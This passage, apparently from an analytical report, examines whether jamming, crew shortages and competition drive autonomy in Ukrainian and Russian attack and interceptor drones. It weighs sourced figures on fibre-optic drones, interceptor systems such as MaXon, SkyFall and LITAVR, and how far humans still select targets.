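The main objection is that an army can beat jamming without giving software more control. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. The drone has no radio link to jam, and the pilot flies it until impact. Ukrainian experts first documented Russian drones of this kind in March 2024, and Ukraine copied the idea within about a week, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews.

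Cables now guide 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). So at most 30% of the force's drones can still need terminal guidance in case their control link is jammed. This counts against the claim that jamming leads to autonomy, because a large force under heavy jamming has mostly chosen to keep its pilots connected.

Pilots can also change frequency. Molloy describes how FPV drones spread from two main radio bands in 2023 across a much wider range by 2025, and jammers along the front could not cover all of it. One soldier told her that his unit often sends one drone to destroy the jamming station before the others follow. The electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary," and most of these measures work only until the enemy adapts.

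Satellite navigation can also be protected. Livingstone (2026), in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*, reported that Russia is fitting its drones with larger antennas that resist jamming, and that Ukraine now needs about twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reported that Russia was expected to introduce antennas with 20 elements in September. These antennas let drones keep using satellite signals, so they rely less on recognising the ground to navigate.

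Defenders of the jamming view reply that cables are limited by range, weight and cost. The range argument has weakened quickly. Fibre-optic drones typically reached 15 to 25 km in January 2026, but Molloy cites later cases of 40 to 50 km and reports of Russian drones reaching 65 km. Even so, middle-strike drones operate in a zone about 240 km deep, far beyond the reach of any cable.

At shorter distances, the weight of the cable spool reduces the drone's payload and makes it less agile, and the cable can snag on trees. In the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, cable drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot them down with shotguns. A drone with terminal guidance can carry a heavier charge and has no cable to break. But its pilot still has to bring it close enough to the target by radio, and the attack fails if the link drops before then.

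Cost is now the strongest part of the reply. The Russian state outlet Vesti, citing the Financial Times, reported that the price of fibre rose from about $4 to $30 a kilometre between spring and November 2026. At those prices, 20 km of fibre went from $80 to $600, and 50 km from $200 to $1,500. *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a Ukrainian company that reported a tenfold rise, and attributes the increase to demand from data centres.

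Even so, drone makers' demand for fibre could reach 146 million km by the end of 2026, 155% more than a year earlier and enough to give about 7 million drones 20 km each. Armies evidently still want the cable at the higher price, though a long shortage could push them towards autonomy software.

The objection is therefore strongest near the front, where a cable can reach, and much weaker beyond about 65 km, where a drone needs either software or a satellite link that survives jamming. The Hornet appears to use both. It can apparently pilot itself over Russian-occupied territory, which makes it less vulnerable to jamming, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* found it very hard to establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the piloting system. Zhluktenko says the operator makes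 the final choice of target.

### Jamming is a form of drone defence

Jamming uses no physical force, so it falls outside counter-drone use as defined here, but it protects an army from attack drones just as interceptors do. If jamming drives autonomy in attack drones, then drone defence drives it too, though in a different way from the one described in the first view.

Kyiv is the clearest example. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December 2026 that two "domes" of electronic warfare protect the city. One stops Shaheds from finding targets by satellite navigation, and the other blocks Shaheds that operators control by radio. He said that, as a result, Russia now shells Kyiv "practically 'at random'" with drones that rely on autonomous guidance. Attacks that day killed at least nine people and injured 49, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic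 Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

Beskrestnov may overrate the defences, since he says "we" built them. But his account fits Murdoch's October report that Russia was giving Gerans image-based navigation, which needs neither of the signals that the domes block. "Autonomous guidance" could mean only this kind of navigation, to a target fixed before launch, or it could mean that the drone chooses its own target when it arrives. The second would be much more serious, but his remark does not make clear which he meant.

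Jamming seems to strengthen the view that counter-drone warfare drives autonomy faster, because defence then encourages autonomy in both the interceptor and the attack drone. It also makes that view less reassuring. Much of the view's appeal came from the idea that autonomous weapons would mostly shoot at machines, but a country that jams attack drones gives its enemy a reason to build ones that can reach a city without a pilot and kill people there.

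Each pressure also increases the other. Jamming the control link can't stop a drone that is controlled through a cable or navigates by camera, so the defender has to shoot it down. That requires more interceptors, which brings back the shortage of time and crews. Those interceptors then have to work despite the jammers that some Russian attack drones carry.

Jamming of attack drones gives a stronger reason than air defence does to let software select targets. An air-defence operator can usually still select a drone by clicking on it, but a pilot whose link has failed cannot approve a target. If the target is a moving truck 100 km behind the front, the attacker has to restore the link, accept that the truck will probably get away, or let the drone choose what to hit.

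## The case that crew shortages and competition drive both

Ukraine is automating drone cargo flights in much the same way as drone attacks. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a group of drones. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month.

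A third view is that armies automate because trained people are scarce and each army fears the other will automate first. This would explain why one person flies several of these drones. Jamming doesn't explain that, although it does explain why they fly without GPS. Crew shortages and competition affect a unit that hunts Shaheds as much as one that hunts soldiers, so the type of target would explain little.

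### Too few people to fly them

*Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) traces how a Ukrainian recruit becomes a drone pilot. Basic military training takes 51 days, and a first drone course takes five weeks. The Azov Corps then adds three or four weeks of its own, for a total of 107 to 114 days. But in *There are no good hands anymore* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), a former air-defence instructor says that troops in all kinds of roles receive just two weeks of training, and that this is too little for air defence.

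Software considerably shortens the specialist part of this training. Soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

School capacity may not be the main limit on training. Matlack and Gill found that three Ukrainian NGOs have trained over 250,000 people since 2022, though in skills ranging from flying to engineering. Mykola Smetaniuk, a training consultant at the Come Back Alive foundation, told RBC-Ukraine (2026), in *Від симулятора до фронту* ("From simulator to front"), that commanders want trained people but won't release a soldier for a month and a half. A drone that a soldier can learn to use in a day might solve that problem, whereas more schools would not.

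Air defence is also short of trained crews. Oleksandr Kamyshin, a Ukrainian official, said around the time of the 2026 Davos summit that Ukraine was making more interceptor drones than it used and next needed to train more crews and extend radar coverage (Novyny.LIVE, *Ukraine produces more interceptor drones than it uses*). By late April, Ukraine had about a thousand interceptor crews (Reuters, *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone*, 2026). A day later, an Air Force spokesman said many new crews were still in training and also lacked equipment (Romanenko, *Ukraine's Air Force explains rate of Shahed UAV interception*, 2026).

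Interceptor pilots are also harder to train. Bower and Martire (2026), in *Interceptor Training and Employment*, describe a Ukrainian course they attended as US soldiers. It began with a flying test for 30 to 40 students who had just finished three weeks of FPV training, and nearly half failed. Those who passed had five more days of instruction, and each interceptor needed both a pilot and a navigator. So a shortage of skilled people should push interceptors toward autonomy harder than it pushes ordinary attack drones.

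In April 2026, Bower and Martire nevertheless called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality" because it needs excellent radars, expensive cameras and unreliable AI models. Two months later, Ukraine announced the Kharkiv interceptor, which comes close to what they had ruled out, although its trials covered only single targets.

Russia seems less short of people. Matlack and Gill cite another study's figure that Russia aims to train 1.5 million drone operators by 2030. In LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026), a deputy commander of Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, said that Russia trains its pilots well and has plenty of people and money. He also said that Ukraine now awards its units points for hitting Russian drone crews, so Russia has to replace pilots as well as add them.

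### One pilot, several drones

Lasar's Group now needs fewer pilots for its heavy bombers, which attack targets 35 to 60 km away and fly for more than 25 minutes each way. Software flies the route, so one pilot can handle up to five bombers, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up the strike, according to Euromaidan Press's *One pilot, five bombers*.

Suppose each bomber takes 25 minutes to fly out, 5 minutes to strike and 25 minutes to return. Flying five bombers by hand takes 275 minutes of pilots' time. If software flies the route out and back, pilots are needed only for the strikes, which take 25 minutes in total, and one pilot can do them all if the bombers arrive one after another. Automating the strikes too would save only those 25 minutes.

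A pilot shortage is therefore a strong reason to automate flying but a much weaker reason to automate target selection. The case for automating target selection gets stronger as the fleet grows, because fifty bombers would need more than four hours of a pilot's attention even with the route automated.

Richard Drake makes the general case for this kind of control in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for RUSI. Drake argues that human attention limits large drone forces, and that operators should set objectives while software handles navigation and coordination. But the operator would still authorise each engagement.

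Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, said that 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance, according to Euromaidan Press. Chulyk sells autonomy modules, so he has a commercial interest in this estimate. With a module, a small drone flies to an observation point, watches for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera. A "drone wall" called DWS-1 would let a few operators manage many interceptor drones, but it was still under development when UNITED24 Media described it.

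Public evidence of similar Russian programmes includes a patent for a carrier drone that releases and retrieves six small scouts on wires (Udinmwen, 2026, *This Russian military drone carries six wired spy copters and retrieves them*). The patent is evidence of interest in the idea, but not of a working system.

Autonomy can also cost more than the labour it saves. Chulyk estimated that an AI drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, against about $700 for a piloted night drone with terminal guidance. Leaving aside savings in pilots' time, the AI drone would have to replace three or four of the simpler drones to justify its price. Sine Engineering says one could replace up to ten in hard missions. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argues instead that armies should spend the money on training, because commanders hesitate to lose expensive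 drones.

Automation does not always reduce the number of people a unit needs. Yevhen Lesin of the Nemesis brigade warned that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people. But Honcharuk, who chairs the brigade's expert council, expects interceptors to launch without pilots.

### Fear of falling behind

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine said it would let Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train AI models on its battlefield data, which include millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Fedorov, then defence minister, presented this as part of a race with Russia. "The future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems," he said in the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world*.

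The stated aim was to increase the autonomy of drones and other combat systems so that they detect targets faster, analyse the situation and "help inform decisions". That describes support for human decisions, though better recognition software would also make it easier to remove the human later. CEPA reported that partners get controlled access to data selected for their needs, while the government keeps the full database. In return, Ukraine gets better software and influence. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as strategic leverage.

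The ministry already trains software on these data to recognise both ground and aerial targets, so one investment serves air defence and ground attack. This detail best supports the view that common causes drive every use.

The fear behind such decisions can trap both sides. Suppose two armies each choose whether to keep human approval or automate target selection. The table shows invented scores for each outcome, with Army A's score first. Higher scores are better.

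| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each army scores one point more by automating, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and get 2 points, although each would have had 3 if neither had automated. The lost point represents control, since neither army can now reliably stop its weapons from hitting surrendering soldiers, civilians or its own troops.

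Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper first released in 2025, sets out five conditions for this kind of trap:

1. Several actors make independent choices.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if nobody did.
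5. Something gets in the way of enforcement, such as the lack of a higher authority or of any means to check compliance.

The third and fourth conditions are enough to ensure that a game played once has only one equilibrium, meaning an outcome where nobody gains by changing course alone. In that equilibrium, everyone seeks an advantage.

Restraint can last if the two sides face the choice repeatedly and a side that cheats risks being caught. Dasdan considers an agreement in which both sides hold back until one detects a violation, after which both automate permanently. The agreement holds if (1 − δ)G ≤ δψv for each side. Here G is the gain from automating while the other side holds back, v is how much better mutual restraint is than mutual automation, δ is the weight a side gives the next period relative to the current one, and ψ is the chance that the other side detects a violation. In the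 table, G and v both equal 1.

With δ at 0.8, the agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 25%. Even 25% may be hard to reach, because footage of a hit looks much the same whether a person or a program chose the target. With δ at 0.4, which might describe an army that fears defeat within months, the agreement fails even if detection is certain.

The war in Ukraine may not fit this model. Dasdan presents the drone war as an illustration of the pressures, "not as a confirmation of the framework", and does not claim that the fourth condition holds for Russia and Ukraine, since a mutual limit on drones might favour one of them. A mutual limit on autonomy might favour Russia. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central goal was to replace soldiers with autonomous systems, because Russia has far more people. If automation helps the smaller army more, Ukraine may prefer a war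 in which both sides automate to one in which neither does. It would then have no reason to want a mutual limit, and its choice to automate would not be a trap.

The drone war also gives little direct evidence about autonomy, because people still fly most of the drones remotely. Dasdan names electronic warfare as the immediate driver of autonomy, and calls the suggestion that recruitment problems add to the pressure a conjecture. That is closer to the jamming view than to the view that crew shortages and competition drive both.

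The trap probably depends on the target, too. If both armies automate interceptors, the main result is that more drones get shot down, and it isn't obvious that either army would be better off if both held back. The fourth condition, that both sides would gain from mutual restraint, is much more plausible for weapons that choose people. Competition may push both uses toward autonomy, but an agreement to hold back would be worth far more for anti-personnel weapons than for interceptors.

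### What a common cause would look like

If shortages and competition are enough to explain autonomy, all uses within one army should automate at a similar pace, though those where software saves more labour could automate faster. Two findings would count against this view: units short of people kept choosing equipment that needs a pilot for every drone, or autonomy stalled in the jobs where it would save the most soldiers.

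The table compares five Ukrainian uses, using accounts from the ministry, LB.ua and Euromaidan Press. The middle column is a judgement based on each mission's length and nature.

| Use | Labour that software could save | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo drones | Most of the flight | Flies a group until the final minutes |
| Reconnaissance drones | The flight out and back | Flies while the pilot turns the camera |
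| Heavy bombers | About 50 minutes per mission | Flies up to five for one pilot |
| FPV drones in Lasar's Group | Little, as flights are short | Very little, as the pilot steers by cable |
| Ground robots | A great deal | Crosses short stretches without a link |

The first four rows fit the labour explanation fairly well. Lasar's Group is especially informative because it draws on the same pool of people for its bombers and FPV drones. It automated the long bomber flights but replaced its radio-controlled FPV drones with fibre-optic ones, which still need one pilot each. The deputy commander said a fibre-optic drone hits on the first attempt, while one with homing may need three or four. When the flight takes only about ten minutes, a reliable hit matters more to the unit than saving the pilot's time.

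Crew shortages create a need for autonomy, but need alone doesn't produce it when the software is too poor or too expensive. Ground robots could take over some of the most dangerous work at the front, but their software can't handle cratered, unmarked roads. Ukrainian forces were already short of soldiers in 2024, yet CSIS reported that they bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones the country built. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* that people still flew most drone missions in September 2026 and that this was changing only gradually.

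Comparing Russia with Ukraine is another way to test whether a lack of pilots is the main cause of automation. If it is, Russia should automate more slowly than Ukraine in the uses where Russia has plenty of pilots. If Russia keeps pace, competition or jamming must matter more.

Interceptor pilots are harder to train than anti-personnel drone pilots, so a shortage of both would put interceptors ahead in autonomy. That lead alone would not show that the type of target matters. A better test would compare interceptors with attack drones that take equally long to learn and use the same amount of a pilot's time. If the interceptors were still well ahead in autonomous target selection, the type of target would matter.

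## What interceptor drones in Ukraine do without a human

The Kharkiv interceptor, which Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 8 June 2026, seems to automate more of the flight than any other interceptor drone with a public combat record.

The operator of MaXon Systems' interceptor drone presses two buttons. The first launches the drone, which climbs to a set altitude and waits. The operator then picks a Shahed on a screen of radar data and presses Start. The drone flies to the target on autopilot, using beacons and its own sensors instead of satellite navigation, and software from an unnamed Dutch company handles the final approach. Oleksiy Solntsev, who runs MaXon, gave this account in an interview summarised in Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026). The operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI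 Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*.

So a human decides whether to attack (in the loop) and then supervises the drone (on the loop). The operator picks a track on a radar screen, and the drone later looks for a Shahed in roughly that place. If two Shaheds are flying close together, the software may have to choose between them. That would be a minor form of target selection, but hardly a worrying one, since both are targets.

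### What the 95% could mean

The ministry did not explain how it calculated its figure of 95%. It could be the share of time, since an operator who spent 30 seconds on a ten-minute interception would leave 95% of it to software. It can't be the share of steps, because the operator does two of the six, leaving 67% to software.

Defence Blog gives a slightly different figure, "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making only minor corrections. This could mean that software did 90 to 95% of the work on each flight, or that 90 to 95% of flights needed no help. If it means the share of flights, a figure of 95% would require about 20 flights, and Solntsev claimed only "several" confirmed kills. Even if 19 of 20 flights needed no help, the true rate could still be about 75%.

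The 95% figure is not a hit rate on either reading, but it is easy to confuse with two others of the same value. DroneXL (2026) reports that Merops, a US-made interceptor that Ukraine uses, hits its target 95% of the time once a pilot has brought it within sight. According to LB.ua (2026), Fedorov, then defence minister, wanted Ukraine to consistently shoot down 95% of all air targets by any means.

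In June, MaXon was still preparing its first order of the system for a military unit. TechRadar's *First UAVs that can stalk and kill Russian Shahed drones autonomously* noted that no independent technical assessment had appeared. The system's top speed of 300 km/h is too low to chase jet drones.

MaXon has said that one crew can launch several interceptors and let the system divide an incoming group among them. This claim comes from TECH WARS's *Off the Trigger* (2026), whose author discloses a link to a company that supplied some of the autonomy equipment. If this works, the operator would approve an attack on a group and software would assign each interceptor a target. The Kharkiv trials did not test this because they covered only single targets.

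### SkyFall, LITAVR, Zerov-8 and the gun turrets

Other Ukrainian interceptors leave more to the pilot. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026) reproduces a report by Maria Varenikova of The New York Times, who watched the manufacturer SkyFall test its P1-SUN against a replica Shahed. The software detected the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot kept flying until the replica's shape was clear, then set the software to follow it and released the controls. Once the interceptor was close enough, the pilot pressed a button to strike.

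SkyFall trained this software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. By June 2026 the company claimed "dozens" of AI-assisted hits on Shahed-type drones since November, among thousands of interceptions. P1-SUN drones had destroyed more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones in 2026 by late April, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026). Even a hundred AI-assisted hits would be about 3% of that total, so pilots made nearly all of the P1-SUN's kills without AI.

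The LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, may be a better sign of what is becoming normal. Its software highlights a target at up to 2 km, depending on the weather. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses Intercept. The drone then steers itself, though the pilot can still control its thrust and detonate it. Every LITAVR built since March 2026 has this software, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*. F-Drones kept the price at 83,000 hryvnias and accepted a lower profit.

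The word "autonomous" does not reliably indicate how much an interceptor does without a human. A catalogue of interceptors by Philip Butterworth-Hayes lists the Zerov-8, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, as an "autonomous interceptor". But its developer says the software detects, highlights and tracks the target "without interfering with the flight". The pilot chooses the direction of approach. The Zerov-8 is therefore less automated than the LITAVR, which flies the last stretch alone.

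Guns are also becoming more automated. Private air-defence groups had destroyed over 60 targets with automated turrets by early November 2026, according to a headline carried by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Varenikova reported that Ukraine also has ground robots with machine guns and software that helps them identify small FPV drones quickly. "Automated" can describe a gun that only aims itself or one that also fires by itself, so the headline is not evidence that any turret selected its own target.

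| System | What software does | What a person does | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaXon interceptor | Flies out, recognises the Shahed, homes in | Orders launch, picks target, orders attack, can cancel | Several kills by June 2026 |
| P1-SUN with AI | Spots the target, follows it, homes in | Flies most of the way, orders pursuit and strike | Dozens of hits by June 2026 |
| LITAVR | Highlights the target, steers the last stretch | Flies out, confirms target, orders attack | Standard on new drones since March 2026 |
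| Zerov-8 | Spots and tracks the target | Flies and attacks | No public count |
| Automated turrets | Aim, and may also fire | Unclear | Over 60 targets by November 2026 |

### Systems that may attack without approval

The most striking evidence against this picture comes from Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster. Asked in May 2026 how Ukraine uses AI, he said that "mostly we use human-on-the-loop" because waiting for human decisions is slower, and that interceptors hit Shaheds much more often this way. The interview appears in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*.

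None of the detailed accounts of MaXon, SkyFall or LITAVR fits a literal reading of this claim, which would mean that most AI-assisted interceptors attack without anyone's approval. In August, experts told RBC-Ukraine that only some interceptors had target-lock software, and that the operator still had to find the drone by eye after radar narrowed down the area.

Hrytseniuk may have meant the stage after a person has ordered the attack, since he described the human's role as arming, disarming and cancelling. UNITED24 Media reverses the labels, calling MaXon's cancel button a "human-in-the-loop" safeguard. Even so, Hrytseniuk, who heads the government's technology cluster, treated waiting for approval as a drawback and did not present it as a requirement.

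A few systems could automate more than MaXon's. SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. An operator could still pick the target while the interceptor waits in the air, as MaXon's already does.

The Bagnet, made by the Ukrainian company Tenebris, is a stronger candidate for an autonomous weapon system. Butterworth-Hayes' catalogue describes it as launching automatically, flying until it can see a target and then ramming it, without relying on GPS or radio. If it has no radio link, nobody could approve or cancel the attack after launch. It would then be an autonomous weapon system if the crew sent it to patrol an area, but not if they sent it after a particular drone. The catalogue gives its speed and range but no combat record. It also lists a shotgun-armed interceptor from Besomar that can fire automatically, but gives no count of how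 often it has done so.

### More interceptors, mostly flown by hand

Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), which also said that production capacity had grown eightfold. Eight times the 2025 output would be about 2,200 a day, which fits Hrytseniuk's statement in May that Ukraine could make more than 2,000 a day. SkyFall says it alone could make 50,000 a month.

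These figures are for production capacity, which has not been the main limit. The Kyiv Independent reported in November 2025 that Ukraine had failed to connect its interceptors into a comprehensive air-defence system, and that cloudy weather was making drones hard to see.

The interceptors' share of kills depends heavily on what officials count. An Air Force commander told Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, that they accounted for 30% of the drones destroyed nationwide in February 2026. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put their share of the Shaheds destroyed in and around Kyiv that month at over 70%, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. Both figures can be true if interceptors are concentrated around the capital. By May, Hrytseniuk said they were destroying most Shaheds.

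Success rates are harder to interpret. The security council said that over 60% of missions succeeded, but did not define a mission. The rate depends heavily on whether it counts every launch or only the interceptors that get within sight of a target. If a pilot gets half of the launched interceptors that far and 95% of those hit, 47.5% of launches succeed.

Gwara Media (2026) reported that Syrskyi also said interceptors destroyed more than 1,500 drones in February. At a 60% success rate, that would take about 2,500 interceptors, little more than a day's production at the capacity Hrytseniuk described in May. Even if the real rate were half that, a few days' production would be enough.

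The share of Russian drones shot down by all methods combined rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*). Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). Both increases came before the Kharkiv announcement, at a time when SkyFall had made only dozens of AI-assisted hits. If interceptors caused much of the improvement, it came mainly from more interceptors and more pilots, and autonomy contributed little.

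From June, the gap between drones launched and drones shot down widened again as Russia sent more jet-powered drones. In response, about twenty Ukrainian firms were developing faster interceptors by September, and two Air Force units were flying one jet-powered model, the Griffen, in combat (Mukhina, 2026, *Twenty Ukrainian firms are racing to catch Russia’s jet-powered Shaheds*).

### What happened when the satellite link slowed down

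By autumn the results against jet drones were much better. Ukraine shot down or jammed 84% of them in one raid at the end of September, a record at the time, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). Some units reported rates of around 80% in October, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

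Many Ukrainian pilots control their drones from far away, some through Starlink satellite terminals. Militarnyi's *Signal Lost at 161 km/h* (2026) reported that new speed limits on the service in mid-October made these terminals harder to use on jet-powered interceptors. The limits would hardly have affected interceptors that needed no human after launch, which suggests that these interceptors still depended on their pilots.

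Ukraine's interception rate against jet drones fell only slightly during the disruption, from 77% to about 74%, according to an Institute for the Study of War finding reported in NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). The small drop does not show that the interceptors worked autonomously, because aircraft, missiles and jamming also stop jet drones, many interceptors use other links, and a difference of three percentage points could be ordinary variation.

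The Starlink slowdown led Wild Hornets, the maker of the Sting interceptor, to rethink its plans for air-launched interceptors. Its spokesman said that companies more dependent on Starlink were worried, and pointed to interest in the European satellite operator Eutelsat, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors*. So at least part of the industry responded to a poor connection by looking for a better one, much as FPV units turned to fibre-optic cable.

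The official monthly totals are little help in judging autonomy because they combine interceptions by interceptor drones with those by guns, missiles, aircraft and jamming. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said the country intercepted 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 4,455 slower attack drones and decoys in October. The September figures were 1,935 and 2,722, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). Part of the increase may come from a change in counting, because the October figure for slower drones explicitly includes decoys.

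Shaheds are also a small share of the drones that Ukrainian forces hit, yet nearly all the detailed evidence on autonomous interception concerns them. Ukrainian forces hit 408,000 Russian drones between January and 22 October 2026, all confirmed on video, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). About 35,000 of them, or 9%, were Shahed-type drones, and the rest were other fixed-wing drones and multirotors (small drones with several propellers).

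### Russian interceptors and foreign buyers

Russia's interceptors are mostly built for those smaller targets. The Yolka weighs 1.3 kg, flies at up to 230 km/h and can engage drones up to 3 km away, according to the Russian state news agency TASS, cited by Butterworth-Hayes. The same catalogue lists the Lys-2, designed to steer itself in the last phase of an interception, and the Molot, whose infrared seeker can track a target independently. These descriptions cover steering and contain little information about who selects the target.

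There are no good figures for how many interceptors Russia has fielded. Its defence ministry said that one crew with the hand-launched Sokol-I was hitting "several aerial targets per day" (quoted in Rozouvan, 2026, *Russia's Sokol-I interceptor used against Ukraine's Leleka, Blyskavka, Hornet UAVs*). This is too little evidence to settle whether Russia, which has more pilots available, is automating air defence more slowly than Ukraine.

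Foreign purchases show demand for cheap interceptors more clearly than demand for autonomous ones. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, they and the Gulf states used hundreds of expensive missiles against Shaheds. Varenikova reported that Ukraine offered them its interceptors without the AI. The offer helped President Zelenskyy reach security agreements in the Gulf, but the number of drones involved is not public.

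The German company Quantum Systems has an order to supply 15,000 STRILA interceptors to Ukraine's National Guard, but has not announced their technical details. Britain was due to receive its first Skyhammer interceptors in May 2026. The manufacturer says they are 70% effective, but that figure covers "all of our activity" and so may mix tests with combat (Rozouvan, *Cambridge Aerospace says Skyhammer turbojet interceptor UAV 70% effective*, 2026). Britain also has a licence to build the Ukrainian Octopus, which has automated target acquisition, and could produce several thousand a month (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions*, 2026).

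### How far counter-drone autonomy has got

Counter-drone use looks most advanced on the first measure, the steps that software can perform. Interceptors can recognise a Shahed, fly to it and strike it, leaving only target selection and approval to the operator. The Bagnet may automate those too.

Autonomous interception is much further behind in numbers. Public sources record several kills for MaXon and dozens for SkyFall, compared with thousands by pilots. LITAVR could change this considerably because its software comes as standard, but it automates only terminal guidance. Most of the growth in interceptors since 2025 has been in drones that people fly.

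The hardest thing to judge is what Ukraine allows interceptor drones to do without a human. According to official descriptions, the Kharkiv system requires an operator's order, while Hrytseniuk prefers human supervision to human approval. Ukraine may already permit more autonomy than its crews' equipment can provide.

### Why a person still picks the target

Varenikova's report calls human confirmation "an ethical, rather than a technological, limitation", but adds that telling friendly forces from enemy ones remains a major challenge. The ethical explanation seems weaker for Shaheds than for any other target, because nobody is on board. If ethics were the main obstacle, armies would probably drop human confirmation for Shaheds first.

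The risk to friendly aircraft is a better explanation. Ukrainska Pravda reported that Ukrainian helicopter crews shot down more than 500 Russian drones in April 2026, so people were hunting the same targets in the same airspace as the interceptors. TechRadar also mentions friendly drones and civilian aircraft as likely complications. Software trained on Shaheds would probably not mistake a helicopter for one in clear daylight, but it might do worse at night, when a distant aircraft is a small warm patch on a thermal camera, and a mistake could kill the crew.

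Poor sensors affect each system differently. A LITAVR pilot confirms the target on camera and can reject anything the software has wrongly highlighted. MaXon's operator picks a mark on a radar screen and may have no more sensor data about the object than the computer has. The operator can still add knowledge from elsewhere, such as a radio report that a helicopter has taken off. An operator can also delay an attack until a drone has passed a village, so that the wreckage and warhead don't fall on it.

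Armies would save little money by removing the person who picks targets, because the task takes so little time. Automating the flight is the expensive part. A P1-SUN costs about $1,000, according to DroneXL, so at a 60% success rate each kill would cost about $1,700 in interceptors. MaXon's drone costs $3,500, so each kill would cost at least that much. The higher price makes sense only if the drone saves scarce pilots or works in weather and mass attacks that defeat them, the two problems MaXon says it built the drone to solve.

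The friendly-aircraft problem could become easier to solve. Ukraine's new defence minister, Evgeniy Khmara, has discussed linking different surface-to-air missile systems into a single tactical network. If such a network also gave interceptors the position of every friendly aircraft, their software would have much of the information that operators have now. An army short of operators could then let the software choose which Shahed to attack, with far less risk to its own aircrews.

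## What attack drones do without a human

In mid-2025 attack drones were about as autonomous as Ukraine's best interceptors are now. Software could finish an attack, but a person nearly always chose the target. CSIS found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", mainly because the AI was not good enough. Some drones could act without direct control, but they typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own. CSIS also noted that the Ukrainian military often uses "autonomous" to mean little more than "unmanned".

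On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Early versions had been unreliable. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

The institute described an apparent exception. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert observed Russia flying a group of six drones whose wings were different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. They reportedly navigated by camera, classified what they saw and selected targets, with no operator authorising the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, but only in test groups of two to six.

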